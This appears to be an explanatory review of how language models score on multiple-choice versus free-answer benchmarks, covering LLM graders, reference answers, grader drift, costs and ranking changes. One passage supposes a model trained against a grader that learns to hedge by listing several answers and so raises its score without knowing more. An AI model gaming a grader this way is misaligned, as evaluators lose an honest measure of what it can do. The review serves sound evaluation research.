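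Graders need much less knowledge when they have a reference answer. Lin tested this by having the same graders mark the same answers to 12 questions with different amounts of guidance. Lin measured the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers instead of differences between graders. This share was 0.880 with the full marking scheme and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

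Without the official answer, graders could still separate good from poor answers to a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On questions that they could check only against the key, the spread between answers fell to about a third. When graders had the full marking scheme, using a stronger model or longer reasoning brought almost no gain, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper models. This part of the study covers only 12 questions, and no people graded the answers, so it measures consistency better than accuracy.

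A reference answer does not help if deciding whether two answers are equivalent requires expertise. Two correct proofs of a theorem may have nothing in common except the conclusion, and a grader who compares them has to understand both. A reference answer also helps little with translations and summaries, which have many good versions. In Lin's study, the scores of essays by different models differed by at most 0.04 of full marks, whatever guidance the graders had. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell them apart.

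A grading model has to follow a suitable reference answer even when it conflicts with the model's own answer, and some models in the experiments by Lee and colleagues often failed to do this. If the reference is right and the model is wrong, relying on the model's own knowledge makes the grading worse.

### Automatic scoring of new kinds of answers

Automatic scoring can work very well for students' answers. Mee and colleagues cite a study by Suen and colleagues in which a system based on a language model scored the short answers from their experiment. After training on a sample of these answers, the system agreed with the human scores 98 percent of the time on average, about as often as the human graders agreed with one another. The next group of students will probably make many of the same mistakes in similar words, which is a reason to expect the system to stay accurate for some time.

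A new language model may write answers unlike those the evaluators used to check their grader. It may add qualifications, offer two answers, or make mistakes that are harder to notice. In Crayton's study, the reference grader's agreement with the scorer varied greatly with the sample. Under a neutral prompt, the grader agreed with about 67 percent of the scorer's flags on a sample with many deliberately difficult responses, and with 23 of 24 on a balanced sample. Results from testing a grader on last year's models may therefore not apply to this year's answers.

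The risk is greater if developers train a model against the grader, because the model can then raise its score by learning which wrong answers the grader accepts. Suppose a matcher accepts every right answer, 3 percent of ordinary wrong answers, and half of the wrong answers that list several possibilities. A model that knows 80 percent of the answers would normally score 80.6 percent. If it learned to list several possibilities whenever it was unsure, it would score 90 percent without knowing anything more.

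Students also learn exam technique, but they don't get thousands of graded attempts at finding a particular examiner's weaknesses. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only when another model grades it. This is a sensible check for large effects, but a real difference between the formats could produce the same pattern.

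The grader can also change. Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of the grading models in five cases, and severity changed in all of them, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. One model became unavailable during the study. An evaluator who switched to the newer grader could mistake the change in severity for a change in the test takers.

The remedy, which comes from human testing, is to keep a fixed set of answers with known scores, called anchors, and have each new grader mark them. In Sunkavalli's study, a set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes in the grader, and correcting the scores with anchors reduced a false decline of 133 points to almost nothing. Anchors made up of old answers won't show how the grader treats a new model's style, so people also have to grade some of the new answers.

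### What each format costs in time and money

For students, time is a strong argument for multiple choice. The extra items that fit into the same testing time make up for the slightly higher reliability of short answers, because a test that is k times as long has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the original reliability. In the experiment by Mee and colleagues, short answers took 27 percent longer, which was more than the typing alone could explain. An earlier study had found that short answers took 3.4 times as long, but its students had already read the questions when they reached the multiple-choice version.

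Testing models with free answers costs no more than testing them with multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they see options. The matcher, the model that compares each free answer with the reference answer, adds little to the cost because comparing two answers takes less work than solving the problem. Chandak and colleagues found that free answers could even cost less when the matcher was Llama 4 Scout, which is smaller than DeepSeek V3.

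In the earlier example, separating two strong models took about 360 constructed-response items or 1,160 multiple-choice items. Grading errors raise the number of constructed-response items needed. With a matcher that accepts 97.7 percent of right answers and rejects 99.9 percent of wrong ones, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on the solar-cell questions, that number would rise to about 450 if the errors were random. If each question costs about the same in either format, the constructed-response test would still cost less than half as much as the multiple-choice test.

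The supply of questions suitable for free answers may matter more than the cost of running them. Chandak and colleagues kept 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. At that rate, a multiple-choice test of 1,160 questions would leave about 740, more than enough to separate the two models. On MMLU-Pro, a first filter kept 5,500 of 12,000 questions, and people then approved 493 of a sample of 800, which suggests that only about 28 percent of the original questions were suitable. At that rate, the same test would leave about 330 questions, and the full multiple-choice version would separate the two models slightly better than the free-answer version.

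### Why statistics from one set of models don't carry over

An item's difficulty and a test's reliability depend on both the test and the people who take it. Examiners can reuse these statistics because next year's students usually resemble this year's. Mee and colleagues chose items that already had statistics from the national licensing exam, and all of them had separated strong from weak students in earlier use. The estimates are still noisy, and in the experiment two multiple-choice versions and four short-answer versions had negative discrimination.

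Models are not a random sample from any population. Developers release several sizes and versions of the same model, and other people then adapt the open ones. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models from a public leaderboard, many of them variants of the same few models. Two versions of Mistral 7B in the data differed by 17 correct answers out of 5,761.

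The formula for a panel of graders also applies to related test takers. Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 models in groups of 20 variants, and the results of two variants in the same group correlate at 0.8 on an item. The models then provide as much information about the item's difficulty as about 62 unrelated models would, since 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 62. If half of the models pass the item, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all 1,000 were unrelated.

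Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated the uncertainty of their correlations. But it isn't always obvious which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

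Reliability also depends on how much the test takers differ. It equals the variance of true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of random error. If random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, a benchmark has a reliability of 0.99 for models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Its reliability is only 0.5 for a group of leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

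*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that the measured reliability of model-graded scores depends on the answers being graded as well as on the grader. In simulations with a fixed grading error rate of 4.7 percent, a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. For real verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5, the coefficient was 0.522, and for the correct verdicts on the same answers it was 0.523. The coefficient was low because of the answers and the checklist, not because of grading errors.

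Item statistics also go out of date as models improve. If half of today's models pass an item with a discrimination of 1, and the next generation is two units of ability stronger, 88 percent will pass it. The item will then give less than half as much information about a typical model. Students' abilities rarely change that much from one year to the next.

How evaluators collect answers can also affect results. Luo and colleagues found that the same models often did better on items that shared a correct answer, such as "Yes" or the letter A. This pattern was stronger when they scored the option letters than the full text of the options. On 250 questions about humorous changes to names, the two Mistral versions got 109 and 113 right, but one scored about 30 points higher than the other when the correct answer was A, and about 35 points lower when it was C. For such models, an item's difficulty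 depends partly on the position of the correct answer, and this effect disappears when the evaluator removes the options.

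## Whether the order of models changes with the format

Few studies have given the same models the same questions in both formats, and their results differ on whether the order of models changes. Chandak and colleagues found that the order changed in many cases, while Suzgun and colleagues found no changes. A larger medical study found that most models kept the same rank, with two clear exceptions.

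### Changes of place on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond

Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models on the questions that passed their human check, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Another model graded the free-form answers by matching them against the original multiple-choice keys. Several small commercial models ranked higher without the options, including GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On MMLU-Pro, the models that fell furthest included Google's Gemma 3 27B and R1-Distill Llama 70B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. On GPQA-Diamond, they included Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Some of the changes were statistically significant, but the researchers mark these only with thicker lines in a chart.

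They think the commercial models rose because their developers had trained them for conversation. This is plausible, but a lasting effect of training should appear on both benchmarks, and they single out different models as falling on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond.

Some of the changes in rank must be due to chance. Suppose 17 models are spread evenly between 30 and 70 percent, so neighbours are 2.5 points apart. On 126 questions, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6 points. If the models took two equally hard tests of this length that measured the same thing, about 45 percent of neighbouring pairs would change places. The share would be lower if the models tended to miss the same questions, but a ranking chart for GPQA-Diamond would show many crossing lines even if the format made no difference.

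The format's effect on scores is much clearer than its effect on the order of models. The best model tested on GPQA-Diamond scored 60 percent without options. If the drop of over 20 percent applies to this model, it scored at least 75 percent with options, or at least 80 percent if the drop is in percentage points.

More recent GPQA-Diamond scores are usually for the multiple-choice version. *VeRA* (2026) reports an average of 79 percent across 16 models, with the highest scores from Gemini 3 Pro Preview (86.7) and GPT-5.1 (86.4). The best model in the earlier study apparently used the options to answer 38 to 50 percent of the questions it would otherwise have missed. If Gemini 3 Pro Preview did the same, it would score between 73 and 79 percent without options. This estimate is rough because the multiple-choice scores cover all 198 questions, including those that make no sense without options.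 But it suggests that much of the room for improvement created by removing the options was gone by the end of 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Six chatbots in the same order

Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots ranked in the same order with and without answer options, whichever of three models graded the answers. The test used news questions from a single day, 6 April 2026. Five chatbots answered 150 questions in six languages, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 100 of them in four languages, for a total of 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9 percent with five options and between 70.2 and 71.1 percent without them, depending on the grader.

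The spread in scores increased. GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, lost 22 points, while Grok 4 lost 13 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 11. Removing lucky guesses would account for much of the increase. Grok 4 led GPT-4o mini by 26 points in the main two-week test. Adding the 9-point difference between their losses would widen that lead to 35 points, and removing blind guessing among five options would by itself widen it to about 32.

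In the two-week test, the bottom three of the six models scored 90.4, 85.0 and 69.0 percent, so a change of format would have had to affect them very differently to reorder them. The top three were within two points of one another. If those three were equally good at free answers, they would still have a one in six chance of coming out in the same order in both formats. The agreement among the three graders adds little evidence, because they graded the same responses and rarely disagreed.

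### Twelve models on medical questions

*From Small to Large* reports the largest of these comparisons, in which 12 models answered 2,576 medical questions in both formats. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the 12, graded the free answers against the keys, and a human expert who checked 50 of its verdicts agreed with 49. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 percent with options to 50.9 percent without them. Part of this fall occurred because the researchers kept questions that are unclear without their options.

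The researchers also report what each model's correct answers cost, and from this we can usually work out its free-answer score to within a point or two. The table shows eight of the 12 models.

| Model | With options | Without options | Place with options | Place without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | about 66% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | about 61% | 2 | 2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | about 49% | 5 | 8 |
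| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | about 57% | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.5% | about 54% | 7 | 6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | about 39% | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | about 50% | 10 | 7 |
| Ministral 8B | 72.6% | about 42% | 11 | 10 |

Only about six of the 66 pairs of models changed order, and five of those included one of the two MedGemma models, which Google trained for medicine. The MedGemma models fell by more than chance can explain when the answer options were removed. MedGemma 27B led GPT-OSS 20B by almost 9 points with options but was level or slightly behind without them, a change of more than five standard errors.

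The researchers suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. But the MedGemma models used the fewest tokens in the free-answer test, about half as many as the next lowest model, counting the prompt. They may therefore have lost marks by writing out less reasoning. They also ran on a different provider's servers from the other ten models. The study can't separate these explanations.

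The top of the table gives the best support so far for the claim that multiple choice hides differences. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus were 0.2 points apart with options and about 5 points apart without them, and the larger gap is more than three standard errors. But most of the change could be due to the greater difficulty of questions without options, in which case harder multiple-choice questions might also have separated the models. On the logistic curve, a gap of 5 points at scores near 63 percent corresponds to about 2 points near 90 percent, and the 0.2-point gap with options is below that by a little under two standard errors.

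Removing the answer options widened the gap between larger and smaller models, but by less than one might expect from such a large fall in scores. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without, and the gap widened in all six pairs. Blind guessing among four options would shrink a lead of 13.4 points to 10.1, so removing lucky guesses would be enough to explain the average change in the gap, but not the fall in scores.

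Removing the options also doesn't remove the advantage of having been trained on a question. The researchers showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question, which the best models did about a quarter of the time. Models scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, by 7.4 points with options and 14.5 points without. These questions may simply be easier, and the gap may look larger without options because scores are further from the ceiling. Even so, a free-answer ranking may partly reflect which models had the questions in their training data.

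### Training for one format

Training copies of the same model differently directly tests whether training can reorder models. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with GLM4-9B, a small open model, in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each. A model passed a question in a format if it got at least two of the three wordings right, and three larger models graded the free answers by majority vote.

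| Training of GLM4-9B | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47.7% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% |
| 30 percent of questions in all four formats | 51.6% | 30.7% |
| All questions in all four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% |

Multiple-choice training raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points and left the score on open questions unchanged. The copies in the second and third rows were trained on the same number of examples. The copy trained on multiple choice scored 1.6 points higher on multiple choice, which is within the margin of error for 2,366 test questions, but 4.1 points lower on open questions, a gap of about three standard errors. A developer who trained only for multiple-choice leaderboards could therefore rise on them without improving on open questions.

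However, the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, which probably made the effect larger. On BIG-Bench Hard, an outside set of reasoning tasks, multiple-choice training raised multiple-choice accuracy by only 1.7 points and lowered open accuracy by 1.1. The experiment also provides little evidence about how much leading developers train for one format, or whether the effect is as large in models that reason at length.

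Models can lose marks because of habits learned in training, even when they know the answer. *MediQAl* (2025), a French medical benchmark, reports that models distilled from DeepSeek models often turned an open question into a multiple-choice one while reasoning. They made up their own options and then tended to answer with just a letter. A grader that compares "B" with the name of a disease will mark it wrong, even if the model's option B was the right disease. R1-Distill Llama 70B belongs to the same family, so this habit may have contributed to its fall on MMLU-Pro.

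### Benchmarks with different questions in each format

Other benchmarks report multiple-choice and free-answer scores separately but don't ask the same questions in both formats. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 art history questions from Italian school exercises and American Advanced Placement exams, in seven formats. Five models scored between 94.3 and 96.5 percent on the 370 ordinary multiple-choice questions, too close to tell apart. Their averages over all seven formats ranged from 64.8 to 82.8 percent.

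In the results of Spinaci and colleagues, the overall order of models changes only modestly between multiple choice and the other six formats, though the top models' scores are much more spread out in those six. The ranking by average score on the six formats has a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the multiple-choice ranking. Gemini 3.5 Flash drops from first to third, and no model moves more than two places. Spinaci and colleagues nevertheless conclude that no model ranks consistently across formats, and that having knowledge and being able to use it are distinct capabilities. Differences between individual formats are large. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6 percent on multiple choice but 23.9 percent on filling blanks without a word list.

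It is also hard to tell how much of the spread comes from producing an answer. The other formats include true/false questions and questions with several correct options, where the model still selects an answer. More than half of the ordinary multiple-choice questions are in English, while all the others are in Italian. A program graded the free completions by how closely their spelling matched the key, so it may have rejected correct synonyms.

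Opus's score of 23.9 percent looks more like a problem with the output than a lack of knowledge about Renaissance painting, because the 12 models averaged about 57 percent on those questions. Asking for a justification of two to four sentences as well as an answer can't have changed the models' knowledge, but when the researchers did so, one model's score on fill-in-the-blank questions with a word list fell by 35 points and another's rose by 41.

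Public health questions show a similar gap between scores in the two formats. According to *Healthier LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.5 scored 92.5 percent on the multiple-choice part of PubHealthBench, while no model exceeded 75 percent on free answers. The free-answer scores leave room for improvement, but we can't tell from these figures whether the order of models changed.

### Why the comparisons disagree

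The table includes only studies that used the same questions in both formats. The graders always had a reference answer.

| Study | Models | Questions | Grader | Level without options | Spread | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues, MMLU-Pro | 17 | 493 | One model | Lower | Not reported | Several changes, some significant |
| Chandak and colleagues, GPQA-Diamond | 17 | 126 | One model | Down by over 20% | Not reported | Several changes, some significant |
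| Suzgun and colleagues | 6 | 150 | Three models | Down 16–17 points | Wider | Unchanged |
| *From Small to Large* | 12 | 2,576 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Down 31 points | Wider | About 6 of 66 pairs reversed |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 copies of GLM4-9B | 2,366 | Three models, majority vote | Down 18–27 points | Slightly wider | Best on multiple choice tied for last |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Models that range from very weak to very strong will stay in mostly the same order on almost any test, as the earlier calculation with a narrow group of models showed. The news study included GPT-4o mini, which was far behind the rest, while 17 models on one leaderboard are bound to include many pairs with similar scores.

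Detecting a change in the order of models takes more questions than an ordinary comparison, because it involves measuring a difference between two differences. Suppose two models both score 90 percent with options and 75 percent without. If they miss questions independently, the gap between them has to change by 13 points to be significant on 126 questions, by 12 points on 150, by 6.6 points on 493, and by 2.9 points on 2,576. The news study could therefore have missed quite large effects of format on the order of its best chatbots, and most of the small changes in order on GPQA-Diamond are weak evidence of an effect of format.

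Training also seems to affect whether the order changes. In the medical study, the two models trained for medicine dropped the most, and in the experiment with GLM4-9B, only the training differed. Two studies of general-purpose models can easily disagree if one includes more models whose developers trained them heavily on multiple-choice questions.

### Which questions survive without options

The studies also differ in how they chose their questions. Filtering removed more than half of the questions in MMLU-Pro but only 72 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. In MMLU-Pro, law, psychology and history lost the most, because questions with numerical answers are more likely to make sense without answer options. Liu and colleagues needed questions that also worked as true/false statements and fill-in-the-blank items, and kept 11,842 of 80,694, or 15 percent. At the National Board of Medical Examiners,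 71 of the 100 medical items still worked without their options.

News questions needed no such filter, because their writers had aimed each one at a specific fact in an article.

Filtering the questions can't create a false effect of format as long as both formats use the same remaining questions, but it limits what the result applies to. A model that writes good answers to legal questions gets little credit for it in a set dominated by physics and mathematics. Rewriting can also change what a question asks. People who checked a sample of Liu and colleagues' rewritten questions judged that about 8 percent didn't preserve the original answer.

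Chandak and colleagues' results suggest that filtering out questions that can't be answered without their options can affect rankings, although they argue that it may not, because such questions simply add noise. On the whole of MMLU-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also fell considerably, which they had not done on the filtered questions. This may be because the larger set made smaller changes detectable or because it covered different subjects. But models may also differ in how well they guess which answer is wanted when a question is unclear, and that would affect the ranking as much as knowledge does.

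### A study that could settle the question

In a decisive study, every model would answer every question in every format, and every grader would mark every free answer. Statisticians could then divide the variation in scores into components, as testers do to measure how much a result depends on the examiner or the choice of questions. Each model would answer each question several times, because otherwise luck in a single attempt would look like an effect of the answer options.

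| Component | What a large value would show |
|---|---|
| Model | Some models are better in both formats |
| Format | Options raise all scores, a change of level |
| Model × format | Options help some models more than others, a change of spread or order |
| Question × format | Some questions depend heavily on their options |
| Model × question | Models know different things, so the test needs many questions |
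| Model × question × format | Particular options help or mislead particular models |
| Grader | Some graders are stricter with everyone |
| Model × grader | Some graders favour particular models |
| Repeated attempts | A model's answers vary by chance |

The component for model and format together is the important one, but it doesn't separate spread from order. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of models' scores in the two formats and r is their correlation, the amount that models lose without options has the variance

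(s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)

The first term comes from a change of spread alone. The second is zero only if the scores in the two formats lie on a straight line, in which case the order of models stays the same. In the medical study, s₁ was about 8 points, s₂ about 11 and r about 0.92. The variance was therefore roughly 24, with about 10 from the wider spread and 15 from scores that departed from a straight line. Random choice of questions would contribute only about 1.5. Without the two MedGemma models, the correlation rises to about 0.96.

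If a study uses only one grader, its results can't show whether some models do better on free answers because the format suits them or because the grader is biased towards them. Multiple choice needs no grader, so the bias would affect only the free answers and would look like an effect of format. The graders should come from several companies, and people should also mark a sample of every model's answers, because all the automatic graders might share the same bias.

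The study should also include a third format, multiple-choice questions with distractors hard enough to lower the average score to the free-answer level. If this format separated the models as widely as free answers did and ranked them in the same order, the advantage of free answers would come from their difficulty. If it didn't, and the graders agreed with people, producing an answer would require an ability that selecting one does not.

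The models should be close in ability, since the dispute is about the best ones, and should include some pairs that differ only in their training. The researchers could also test how much the choice of questions matters by comparing multiple-choice rankings on the questions that pass the filter with rankings on those that don't. Both sets of rankings would be multiple-choice, so the format couldn't explain a change in order between them.

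Liu and colleagues have already built much of the material for a larger study, with 2,366 test questions in four formats and three wordings, but they ran it on only a few models from two families. Twenty models answering 2,400 questions three times in each of three formats would produce 432,000 answers. At the rates *From Small to Large* recorded for GPT-5.6 Luna, these would cost about 1,000 dollars before grading, so cost is not a serious obstacle.
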